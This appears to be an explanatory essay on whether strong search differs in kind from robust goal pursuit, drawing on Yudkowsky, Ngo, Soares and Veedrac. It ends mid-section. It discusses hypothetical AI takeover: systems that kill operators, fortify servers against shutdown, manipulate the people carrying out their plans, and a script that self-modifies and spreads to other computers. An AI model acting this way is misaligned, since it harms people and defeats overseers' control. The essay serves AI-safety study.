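# Whether weak and strong optimization differ in degree or in kind

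## Two senses of "optimization" and what a difference in kind would be

In mathematics and engineering, optimization means finding the best available option, or at least a good one, by a stated criterion, such as the cheapest delivery route or the lightest wing that will carry the load. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence also call a system an optimizer when it brings about a particular outcome despite obstacles, as a person does who misses the train and takes the bus to a meeting instead. Some of these writers think that a machine good enough at finding options will end up acting this way too. Others think the two abilities are separate, and that a machine could be very good at one and lack the other. Several arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depend on which view is right, because they start with a system that finds very good options and end with one that overcomes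 attempts to stop it.

### Search and robust pursuit

Suppose a program designs footbridges by generating about a million designs, calculating the weight and strength of each, discarding the weak ones and printing the lightest of the rest. It then stops. If the steelworks later delivers a poorer alloy, the printed design does not change, and the bridge may fall down. This program performs *search*, which means selecting, from many options, one that ranks high by some criterion.

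A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without comparing any options. Yet the room stays near 20 degrees on mild and frosty nights, and with the window ajar. This is *robust pursuit*, which means bringing about the same target outcome across a wide range of perturbations. The thermostat is a modest case, since it can't keep the room at 20 degrees if the boiler breaks or there is a heatwave.

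The *target* of a process is the set of outcomes it is said to aim at, which for the thermostat is temperatures close to 20 degrees. Aiming in this sense doesn't require wanting anything. A *perturbation* is a change in conditions, before or during the process, that would push the outcome off target if nothing compensated for it. A *plan* is a list of actions fixed before events unfold, while a *policy* is a rule for choosing each action based on what the system has observed.

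Home heating can follow a plan or a policy. Suppose a program reads tomorrow's weather forecast, tests thousands of on-off schedules in a simulation of the house and loads the best one into a timer. The schedule is a plan, and the timer carries it out *open-loop*, without feedback from the world. The thermostat runs a policy *closed-loop*, with feedback. The schedule may do better than the thermostat if the forecast is right, because it can start the boiler before the cold arrives, but a wrong forecast can leave the house cold. The same program could have searched through policies instead of schedules, and might then have picked the thermostat's rule. The result therefore depends on which options the program searches through as well as how hard it searches.

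Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, and Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, draw similar distinctions. Flint defines optimization by its robustness to disturbance. No formal definition is generally accepted, as the research group Dovetail acknowledges in its wiki page *Defining optimization*. The page's hard cases include a bottle cap, which keeps water within a tiny region of space but which hardly anyone wants to call an optimizer.

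### Measuring search in bits

The usual measure of search comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) is to count all the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and turn the resulting fraction into bits:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

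Suppose the bridge program chooses among 2^20 (1,048,576) designs, and 1,024 of them, including the one it prints, are at least as good as the one it prints. That fraction is one in 1,024, which gives a score of 10 bits. If it had printed the single best design, the fraction would have been about one in a million and the score 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction. From here on, *search power* means how small this fraction is, so a program can have more or less of it.

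To get a number from the formula, someone has to supply three things it does not contain. One is the option space. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, made of about 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a car, so the Corolla scores an enormous number of bits if the option space is all arrangements, but far fewer if it is all working vehicles. For the bridge program, the space is at least written down. Demski observes that a controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, takes only one path, and the "space" consists of things that might have happened but did not.

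The number of bits also depends on where the ranking comes from. Thirty coin flips always produce some string, and under a ranking that puts exactly that string on top, the coin has achieved 30 bits. In a follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that a ranking is justified only if stating it shortens the total description of one's present and later observations. This rules out the coin's ranking, but it doesn't address Armstrong's objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the bits measure how rare a solution is and not how much better it is. A machine might find a solution thousands of bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong sees little to fear in that. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to fix this by using utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, but leaves the problem unsolved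 for now. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring to the list changes the result of one candidate formula.

The measure also depends on the baseline, because a one-in-a-million result is improbable only relative to some distribution. A good bridge design scores far fewer bits when compared with what a competent engineer would quickly sketch than when compared with a random draw from all possible designs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which gives the probabilities that hold if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. A commenter there objected that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and how much harder is roughly what one hoped to learn from the measure.

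The measure also ignores the resources an optimizer uses. Readers pointed out at the time that exhaustive search, which tries every option, gets the highest possible score. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately, by defining intelligence as efficient optimization. But the measure ignores the difficulty of the task too. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares finding the number that must be added to one given number to reach another with finding the true and false settings that make a long logical formula true. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each, solving either one scores the same number of bits, even though any pocket calculator can do the first and nobody knows a method that does the second quickly in every case.

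The formula's most important limitation for the dispute between search and robust pursuit is that it scores one outcome on one occasion. Suppose the room could end the evening at any whole number of degrees from 1 to 32, all equally likely without heating control, and closer to 20 is better. On an evening when the forecast holds, the timer and the thermostat both deliver 20 degrees, which is one outcome in 32, so each scores 5 bits. The next evening, the wind changes unexpectedly. The thermostat delivers 20 degrees again, but the timer, on its fixed schedule, leaves the room at 12. Since 17 of the 32 temperatures are at least that close to 20, the timer scores less than one bit. The first evening's scores did not distinguish the two devices. To do that, one would have to average scores over many evenings and decide which evenings to include.

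Yudkowsky's essays also contain an idea close to robust pursuit, but it is separate from his formula. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves, whereas nobody can predict where billiard balls will come to rest without following every collision. *Measuring Optimization Power* turns this contrast into a criterion for when an observer should find it useful to talk about optimization. A system meets the criterion when our disturbances make its intermediate steps unpredictable but leave its narrow final outcome predictable. The number of bits the formula gives does not depend on whether a system meets this criterion.

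*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a function with an adjustable level of "optimizing power". At zero power, the probabilities of states of the world stay unchanged. As power increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit probability concentrates on the states where the target is highest. None of these conditions concerns disturbances along the way. The function's output is also a distribution over states of the world, so the definition treats finding a good state and bringing it about as a single step. That simplification may be harmless for the paper's purposes, but whether the two can be treated as one is the point at issue in the present dispute.

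### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether strong optimization is "just more" of the weak sort can be a conceptual question or a causal one. The conceptual question is whether robust pursuit is the same property as search, only in a larger amount. The causal question is whether adding more search reliably produces robust pursuit.

A difference in kind can arise automatically from a change in degree, as it does when water boils. Unlike liquid water, steam fills any vessel and escapes through any hole, so it is natural to say that the two differ in kind. Yet anyone who keeps heating an open pan of water will get steam, without intending to and without adding an ingredient. Showing that robust pursuit is a separate property from strong search therefore does not show that someone building ever stronger search programs will avoid producing it, and showing that strong search tends to produce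 robust pursuit does not show that they are the same property.

With two possible answers to each question there are four positions, and each has an everyday counterpart.

| | More search reliably brings robust pursuit about | More search does not reliably do so |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust pursuit is the same property in a larger amount** | Adding water makes a shallow bath deep | A ladder to the Moon is only a longer ladder, but it collapses long before it gets there |
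| **Robust pursuit is a different property** | Heating water turns it into steam | Heating water never turns it into wine |

Participants in one online exchange fall into three of the four boxes. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, belongs in the same box as the wine. Skalse compares a computer that solves very large linear programs (a standard type of allocation problem) with one that solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from switching it off. The first may even be the better solver. Skalse knew of no good argument that the first kind of machine would turn into the second merely by becoming more powerful.

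One commenter suggested, without being sure of it, how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. If a learning system whose only job is to fill in missing pieces of a stored data set became capable enough, it might work out that its own operations affect the data it will see, and begin to choose its guesses for those effects. Another commenter insisted that there had never been two kinds of optimization. Every solver is a physical machine that rearranges matter, so on this view it has always been acting on its environment, within guardrails that may fail. A reply in the same thread objected that every running computer changes its surroundings, for instance by warming them, but that this is far from systematically pushing them towards a particular state. That objection seems right as far as it goes.

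The ladder position can be coherent even though, if robust pursuit is just a large amount of search, enough search must produce it. The amount needed may be more than any real machine can supply, or the search may grow only in one area, as when a program keeps getting better at designing bridges and at nothing else.

The word "more" is also ambiguous. Another commenter on Skalse's post agreed that a solver will not generally rebuild itself into something that steers the world, but pointed out that a training procedure can do the rebuilding from outside. Training is a search through possible settings of the system being trained. So the question about causes can refer either to search that a finished system carries out while it runs or to search by the process that made it, and a person could consistently give different answers for the two.

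### Four tests for a difference in kind

The distinction between degree and kind has a long history in a dispute about animal minds. Darwin wrote that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), who argue against him, report that comparative psychologists have mostly followed him since. The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), gives the usual definitions. Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, and a single such property is enough. Things that differ in kind may also differ in degree in other ways.

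Adler then divides differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a paper on an earlier book of Adler's, defines the superficial sort precisely. Two things differ superficially in kind when only one of them has some property, and the full explanation is that it has more of a graded quantity than the other, with a critical threshold between them. The standard example is ice, water and steam, where the graded quantity is the motion of the molecules. A radical difference is one that no such threshold explains. If robust pursuit appeared in every system above some number of bits, and because of those bits, the difference would be superficial in this sense, but the pursuit would be no less dangerous.

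Economos also warns that a difference in kind is a weaker claim than it sounds. By the definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Some apparent cases may also depend on the choice of model. A single molecule, for example, lacks a temperature because physicists do not define temperature for single molecules. Applying the phrase to optimization requires a more definite test, and at least four can be drawn from the literature.

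The simplest is whether a system can have either property without the other. The footbridge program searches but pursues nothing, and the thermostat pursues a temperature without searching. Skalse offers a more serious pair, the linear-program solver and a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The learner comes to push its environment steadily in one direction but runs no search inside. These examples are good evidence that the two properties are distinct, but weaker evidence about powerful systems. Thermostats show that a little robustness is possible without search, but Demski, who takes the distinction seriously, thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

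One can also look for a new mechanism. *Darwin and the golden rule* (2022) argues that, for minds, the best sign of a difference in kind is a mechanism with emergent properties, and that recursive thinking is one such mechanism, found in humans but not in other animals. In the heating example, the candidate mechanism is the feedback loop, which consists of a sensor, a comparison with the set temperature, and a switch that acts on the result. Letting the timer's program compare ten times as many schedules adds none of these parts.

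A third approach is to interfere with both systems in the same way and compare what happens. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer while the timer carries on as before. The result depends heavily on the choice of interference. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a test of this sort to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Suppose someone rewires the house so that the boiler's switch turns on an air conditioner. An ordinary thermostat keeps its old rule, so it calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. It can compensate for the open window but not for the rewiring, whereas a person in the same room would notice the change and start using the switch the other way round.

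The last question is whether the new property appears abruptly as some underlying quantity grows. Search power has a scale in bits, whatever its faults, but robustness may have no single scale. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) points out that a system can withstand one sort of disturbance and not another. Its example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a pattern called a glider gun keeps emitting small moving shapes called gliders. One could flip each cell in turn, run the game for 1,000 steps and see which flips stop the production of gliders. The result would be a long list of harmless and fatal flips, and it is unclear how to reduce that list to one number that could rise abruptly. Flint sees no jump, but a continuous range of systems between a ball rolling into a valley, which recovers from a few kinds of disturbance, and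 a robot that carries the ball there, which recovers from many more.

These tests can give different results for the same pair. Water turns to steam abruptly at ordinary pressure, but steam involves no new mechanism, only the same molecules moving faster and farther apart. Even the abruptness depends on the pressure, since above about 218 atmospheres water passes from liquid-like to gas-like without boiling. The thermostat and the timer differ in mechanism and in how they respond to an open window, but no single quantity increases from the timer to the thermostat, so the test of abruptness can't be applied. Buckner, in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, argues that where slightly modified intermediate forms abound, the choice of criteria for sorting things into kinds becomes arbitrary. That may overstate the problem here, since some of the tests matter more to practical decisions than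 others. Someone deciding whether to run a stronger search program would benefit more from knowing how it will respond to interference than from knowing whether its inventor would call the mechanism new.

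## The view that strong enough search steers the world by itself

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that a strong enough search pushes the world towards its target even if nobody built it to pursue anything. His oldest example involves no mind, though many people resist the view because steering seems to require a mind that wants something.

### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a pocket device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and then tosses a coin, the coin will land heads, because time resets whenever it lands tails. The device can't break the laws of physics, and if the specified outcome is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before that outcome occurs.

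In the story, the pump's owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner holds a photograph of her up to its scanner and sets it to favour histories in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her out of the building, which moves her farther from the centre but kills her.

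The pump in the story makes a reset less likely as her distance grows, but a simpler version would reset every time she stays inside. Suppose that without the pump there is a probability of 0.001 that someone carries her out and 0.009 that an explosion blows her out, and that otherwise she stays inside. The pump removes the histories in which she stays inside, leaving two possibilities with a combined original probability of 0.01, which is −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The explosion is still nine times as likely as the rescue, so its probability is now 0.009 ÷ 0.01, or 90%, even though the pump does nothing to favour explosions over rescues.

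Forbidding explosions as well works only in the simplified version, where the rescue is then the one way out left. The rescue has a probability of 0.001, so the pump applies about 10 bits of optimization and someone carries the mother out. Real buildings have more than two ways out. When the owner in Yudkowsky's story rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no list of bans will be complete, and that the only safe machine of this kind is one built to apply all the standards by which its owner would judge the result.

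Ten bits can also produce a much worse result. Suppose the owner demands that she be 100 metres away within a minute. No rescuer can do this, but one explosion in nine would. The probability is again 0.001, or about 10 bits, but meeting the demand now requires an explosion. The harm therefore comes from a stricter demand that rules out the harmless routes and leaves the harmful ones, rather than from more search power in itself.

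The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. It resets almost every history in which the owner presses the button, which is supposed to exclude results that would upset the owner. As the owner reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes them. Neither a dead owner nor a satisfied one presses the button, so both kinds of history pass the filter. This matters more to the dispute over search and robust pursuit than the explosion does, because it looks like a machine defending itself against interference, yet the pump has no model of its owner and no wish to keep running.

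The pump has an advantage over any search program because it filters actual outcomes rather than predicted ones. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that the essay isn't about AI. It is about how much information it would take to specify everything a person wants from a rescue. The claim that strong search is dangerous no matter what carries it out appears more directly in a later debate.

### The work and the engine

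In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, in a written exchange published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Ngo thought that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while having much less tendency to pursue goals in it. They discussed this for hours, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to single out any one reply as the main argument. The replies below answer particular questions.

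Ngo asked whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the field counts as searching, and cited Demski's distinction between selection and control. Yudkowsky replied without taking up the distinction. He described a paperclip maximizer, a standard example of an imaginary AI that tries only to make as many paperclips as possible, and suggested thinking of it as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If building microscopic machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that was already true before anyone built an AI, and a process strong enough to find the best outputs for making paperclips will find that plan. This is why Yudkowsky said that "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search".

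The idea grew out of an unpublished short story by Yudkowsky about a time loop that has to be consistent with itself. The loop kills the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise have stopped the traveller from going back. Yudkowsky already had human intelligence and biological evolution as examples of strong optimization, but reported understanding the general idea only with this third example.

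Ngo asked why a strong search should not have limits or blind spots. Yudkowsky granted that even a superintelligent AI would be far weaker than the time machine, which could buy winning lottery tickets. But he argued that if a person can see that some action yields a certain number of paperclips, they should expect the AI to get at least that many, since it won't miss a strategy that a person can see. That seems right about an AI that already chooses its actions to get paperclips. Ngo then asked the harder question of why training should produce such an AI when other kinds would score just as well. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard one optimizes, and that the easiest way to solve many subproblems is often a set of general patterns that work for all of them.

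Ngo suggested a system that writes down plans for people to read but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked by what criterion it would pick the plans. If its job is to design molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. The person is then one more link in the causal chain. Yudkowsky called such a planner *consequentialist*. In this debate, the term describes a system or plan whose actions have been selected for their expected outcomes, and it has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name. Yudkowsky said that a planner that isn't consequentialist would be like water that isn't wet, because the term applies to "the work you're trying to do" and not to the thing that does it.

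Ngo's most careful counterexample was a planner for hypothetical problems. Given a made-up situation and a goal, it returns a plan for getting from one to the other. Ngo suggested that this differs from a system trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky conceded that the idea is coherent and that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that training might not produce a planner that confines itself to hypothetical cases, and that a plan that would kill its operators in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. He added that if someone described the actual world to the planner as another hypothetical case, it would plan for the actual world without any change to the planner itself.

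Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that the planner only describes plans, whereas the feared AI carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said a single line of code would turn the planner into the dangerous system.

The heating program from the previous section, which tests schedules in a simulated house, suggests that this view is partly right. Connecting its output to a real boiler lets it heat a house without any change to the search. But the schedule still runs open-loop, so the program affects the house without pursuing its goal robustly. Robust pursuit requires reporting the room's temperature back to the program and having it compute a new schedule each time. That may take only a few more lines of code, so Yudkowsky's warning about how close the two systems are largely holds. Whether the program would make good use of the reports remains an open question.

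Ngo also wondered whether training could lead a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. On this view, even a short high-level plan can be dangerous if it was hard to find. By contrast, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe but useless.

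Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics, saying it would plausibly be much easier to build a system that proves theorems at a superhuman level without being "agentic" in Ngo's sense. Yudkowsky also rejected a summary in which an AI that solves hard problems *must* search in a general way, because very little is necessary across all possible designs. The claim was about which designs people will stumble on first, and Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars and finding that it can drive blue ones. So at least this part of the view is about what causes robust pursuit, and about what is likely rather than logically inevitable.

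Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky reasoned from robust pursuit to search. A person placed in different environments gets food in each, so something inside them must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. A cat may not search as it pounces on a mouse, but its brain changed a little after each earlier miss, so the search happened in the past. These examples are reasonable grounds for expecting a search somewhere behind much robust pursuit. But they don't show that there is robust pursuit behind every search, which is what the view needs.

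In the comments under the dialogue, one reader used "outcome pump" for anything that reliably brings about an outcome as conditions vary, however it works, and "consequentialist" for anything built to predict the results of its actions and choose among them. Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The reader took Yudkowsky and colleagues to be making the stronger claim that every outcome pump is also a consequentialist, and offered fires and black holes as apparent counterexamples. A fire will reduce a wooden house to ash from many starting points, but it predicts nothing, and nobody can give it a different target.

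Yudkowsky replied that one should forget about consequentialists in that sense and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. He advised understanding the work before the engines, as in physics, because the notion of work already contains nearly all the key ideas. A follow-up comment suggested that physics may have gone the other way, with people arriving at the abstract idea of work by thinking about particular engines. Yudkowsky's advice also has a drawback here, because the timer and the thermostat do the same work on any evening when the forecast holds, so looking only at the work doesn't distinguish them.

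### Counting the plans that would work

Readers found the point about work hard to pin down. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to explain it through a lightly fictionalized conversation with John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety. Raemon is the online name of Raymond Arnold. The argument in the conversation goes as follows:

1. Imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nobody chooses a plan or acts on one.
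2. Most of the plans on the list don't work.
3. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and, somewhere along the way, consequentialism. Both help with nearly any goal, and consequentialism is fairly simple to specify.
4. Human values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify, so most ways of acquiring resources ignore or violate them.
5. An "oracle", meaning an AI that only answers questions, will therefore probably return a harmful plan when someone asks it how to cure cancer, even if it is honest and has no aims of its own.

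Raemon doubts that people reading the plans could reliably identify and discard the bad ones, and notes that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth adds that there are so many possible plans that acceptable ones are extremely rare, though people tend to picture an oracle producing 100 plans of which perhaps half are reasonable. Training the oracle to produce only reasonable-looking plans may not help either, since it might then produce harmful plans that look reasonable.

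Steps 2 to 4 are about how many plans of each kind exist, but step 5 is about which plan the oracle will print. The conclusion follows if the oracle chooses more or less at random among the plans that work, but it may not choose that way. In the burning building example, the pump was more likely to produce an explosion than a rescue because the explosion had a probability of 0.009 and the rescue 0.001. If a rescue had been nine times as likely as an explosion, the pump would have saved the mother nine times out of ten. A system that has learned from human writing starts from a distribution in which most plans for curing cancer involve laboratories and clinical trials, and few involve seizing power.

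A defender of this view can answer that the starting point matters less as the target gets harder. If no ordinary plan would work, requiring a plan that works rules them all out, just as requiring 100 metres in a minute ruled out the rescuers. So the counting argument, though weak for tasks that ordinary methods could accomplish, is stronger for tasks they could not.

### From chess to the galaxy

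Ngo's objection, in a comment on the dialogue, was to leave the argument as it was and change the task. In place of curing cancer, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* could have been about any of these, in roughly ascending order of difficulty:

- beating a chess grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- proving the Riemann hypothesis
- founding a billion-dollar company
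- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the United States
- solving the problem of aligning AI
- taking over the galaxy

Ngo wrote that the argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring resources, and that it very probably fails for the poem. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. The wording is the same in every case, so the argument alone can't establish whether a cancer cure is more like chess or more like taking over the galaxy. People need a good deal of goal-directedness to cure diseases, but evolution did not shape people for abstract thinking, which is why machines overtook them so easily at chess. The same might happen with medicine. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo had already pointed out that AI systems met several of the field's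 "grand challenges" while being far less general than people had thought necessary.

The replies offered several places to draw the line. A commenter called DaemonicSigil proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and running a company are both hard, but only the second is entangled with the world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but argued that running a company with a real product and strong competitors must be above it, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general.

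Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that a person told to win at chess by any means would not study the game but would get a copy of a strong chess program. Chess programs don't do this because their designers can describe the whole space of options, the legal moves, and the programs search only those. Another commenter, Ruby, went further and doubted that even chess would be safe with an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which might drug its grandmaster opponent or fortify its servers so that nobody could switch it off.

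Ngo agreed with most of this, including that a highly capable, highly goal-directed AI will misbehave on almost any task, but said that it missed the question. Ngo wanted to know how goal-directed the *first* AI able to do a given task will be. More goal-directed systems would do these tasks better, but if a less goal-directed one can do them well enough, then selecting for good performance need not produce a dangerously goal-directed system. Ngo compared this to human evolution. People took over the planet without first being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had pushed them towards tasks like taking over, while training might push machines towards tasks like proving theorems.

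Neither Zvi's reply nor DaemonicSigil's relies on search power alone. A chess program can search far more deeply than any person and stay harmless, because every option it considers is a chess move. The danger begins when the options include actions in the world, and a search can become much stronger without ever including them. The view is therefore defensible only as a claim about strong search through plans for the real world.

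### Plans that start a pursuer

The best argument for the view is probably in Soares's comment on the same post. Soares argues that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write down the full plan for a hard task in advance. If a biologist will run 20 experiments, each with ten possible results, a complete plan would need instructions for 10²⁰ sequences of results. In many of them the right response would be to rethink the theory, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for each one. But "hire a biologist" fits on a single line. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan, because it only has to work through the results that actually arrive.

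An oracle with a hard enough task can then give only a few kinds of answer. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory or time, which makes it useless. It can return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, and somebody has to make sure the reasoner is safe. Or it can take in observations as they arrive and return one action at a time, in which case the supposed oracle is itself the system that acts.

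The strongest argument that search leads to robust pursuit is therefore that the best plan for reaching a hard target may be to start a system that robustly pursues it. A search can find that plan without pursuing anything itself, just as the heating program could recommend a thermostat.

Search tends to favor a system that pursues its target, because differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a timer, loaded each evening with the best schedule for the forecast, keeps a room within a degree of 20°C on 60% of winter nights, while a thermostat does so on 95%. If the nights are independent, the timer will succeed on all 31 nights of January in about one year in 7.5 million, and the thermostat in about one year in five. A search that ranks options by their chance of success over the whole month will therefore rank the thermostat far higher. The advantage of anything that observes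 and corrects grows with the length of the task and the number of surprises along the way.

The inference has four premises, and some of the examples above fail at least one. The target has to be one that no fixed list of actions reaches reliably, which rules out writing out a proof. The options have to include building or starting something that reacts to events, which rules out a choice among chess moves. The search has to rank its options by whether they would succeed, rather than, for instance, by how closely they resemble a human expert's proposals. And someone has to carry out the winning plan. If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows without any assumption about what the searching system wants.

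It is a matter of judgement how many important tasks meet the first premise. Soares thought curing cancer might not, since very fast trial and error might be enough. Commenters disagreed about how much a plan could do without a reasoner, even in chess. One was sure that the champion Magnus Carlsen would easily beat a beginner who had studied a chess book written by God. Another replied that if God can predict Carlsen perfectly, half a page listing the beginner's moves would be enough for the beginner to win. Both could be right, because a fixed plan can reach any target in a world that its author can foresee in enough detail, and a pursuer is needed only to the extent that the author can't.

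### A text predictor that answers with a program

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, illustrates this inference with a story about a language model. Veedrac was responding to a remark in *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The model in the story only predicts text, which it does very well. It has no wants, no memory between queries, and no concept of itself as a particular machine in the world. Each time it runs, it does the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought.

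A language model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model returns a shell script, a short program of operating-system commands. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The model had to guess the name of the command for running itself, and it guessed wrong. It did not need a hidden motive to write the script. It only needed to recognise that a good language model can write simple programs and that a helpful expert might use one for the job.

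The owner doesn't run the script, but Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. Or one of its many queries might have returned a proposal to improve coordination by measuring the time left and passing that on to later queries. Other queries might have led to changes that let the script modify itself, spread to other computers on the network and record results in a shared database. By the end, a swarm of programs is working to get paperclips, while the model that answers each query is no smarter than before and still has no goals of its own.

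Veedrac places the search at a different point than Yudkowsky does. In Veedrac's story, the search happens during training and produces a model that gives very good answers without searching when it answers. Veedrac worries about the quality of the answers, which the essay calls "optimality", because some very good answers to practical questions do enormous damage. This is a causal claim of the steam-from-water kind. Veedrac doesn't treat the model and the swarm as the same sort of thing, and even calls it a pure coincidence that starting a self-improving agent is a good way to get paperclips.

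A reader summarizing *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* in the comments defined agency as the ability to hit a target across a wide range of environments, which is close to robust pursuit. The reader wrote that optimizing very hard for anything leads to powerful capabilities, and that few capabilities are as generally powerful as agency. Veedrac accepted most of this but saw agency as a way to use power rather than a source of it, since a dog is an agent and isn't dangerous.

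Another commenter objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is just a number on paper, even if the equipment needed to get it is hazardous. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because so few other outputs were possible. There are a great many possible books, and Veedrac thought that a book optimized hard enough could end the world. The chess discussion reached a similar conclusion, that the range of options matters as much as the strength of the search.

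The sharpest criticism was that the essay presents an intuition as an argument and that its terms are too loose to support one. The critic's example was the idea that agency is "orthogonal" to optimization power, meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. The critic called this false on any reasonable definition of the two. Veedrac defended a narrower point, that working out the steps of a good plan is a separate skill from carrying the plan out or wanting someone to. The critic answered that one has to think while carrying out a plan as well as beforehand. The critic added that a single line of code may separate an oracle from an agent when ability is unlimited, but that this is a misleading picture of realistic systems. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its actions step by step, on demand.

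The critic has a point about the script. Veedrac calls the script an agent from the start, because it has a stated goal and a routine for advancing that goal. But as the model first writes it, the script only collects ideas, turns each into code and runs the code. It never counts the paperclips or tries something else if an idea fails. That makes it a plan with many parts, more like the timer than the thermostat. Feedback enters only in the imagined sequel, when later queries begin to measure progress and pass the results on. The story assumes that a real model's answers would stay good enough, over hundreds of such steps, to build that feedback and benefit from it.

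## The view that robust pursuit of a target is a separate property

The script in Veedrac's story could not correct its course until later queries began to measure progress and pass on the results. Many people who treat robust pursuit as a separate property start from the idea, older than any writing on AI risk, that correcting a course requires something that finding a good plan does not.

### Purpose as feedback

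During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a goal. Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn this idea into a classification of behaviour. Their 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, calls behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though someone designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement does not work towards a final condition. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. Its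 remaining error at each moment determines how it steers next, which engineers call negative feedback.

The paper also counts some behaviour as purposeful even though no feedback arrives during the act. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. An engineer can also set a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine can't detect light. The heating timer from the first section runs open-loop, so the 1943 classification already groups it with the snake and separates it from the thermostat. The classification doesn't depend on how many options anyone compared.

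Feedback alone does not guarantee that a system reaches its target. Suppose a machine steering towards a lamp is 2 degrees off course and makes each correction 1.5 times as large as the error. It overshoots by 1 degree, then by 0.5 the other way, then by 0.25, and soon points at the lamp. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, it overshoots by 3 degrees, then 4.5, then 6.75, and keeps getting further off. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare these growing swings to the tremor of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

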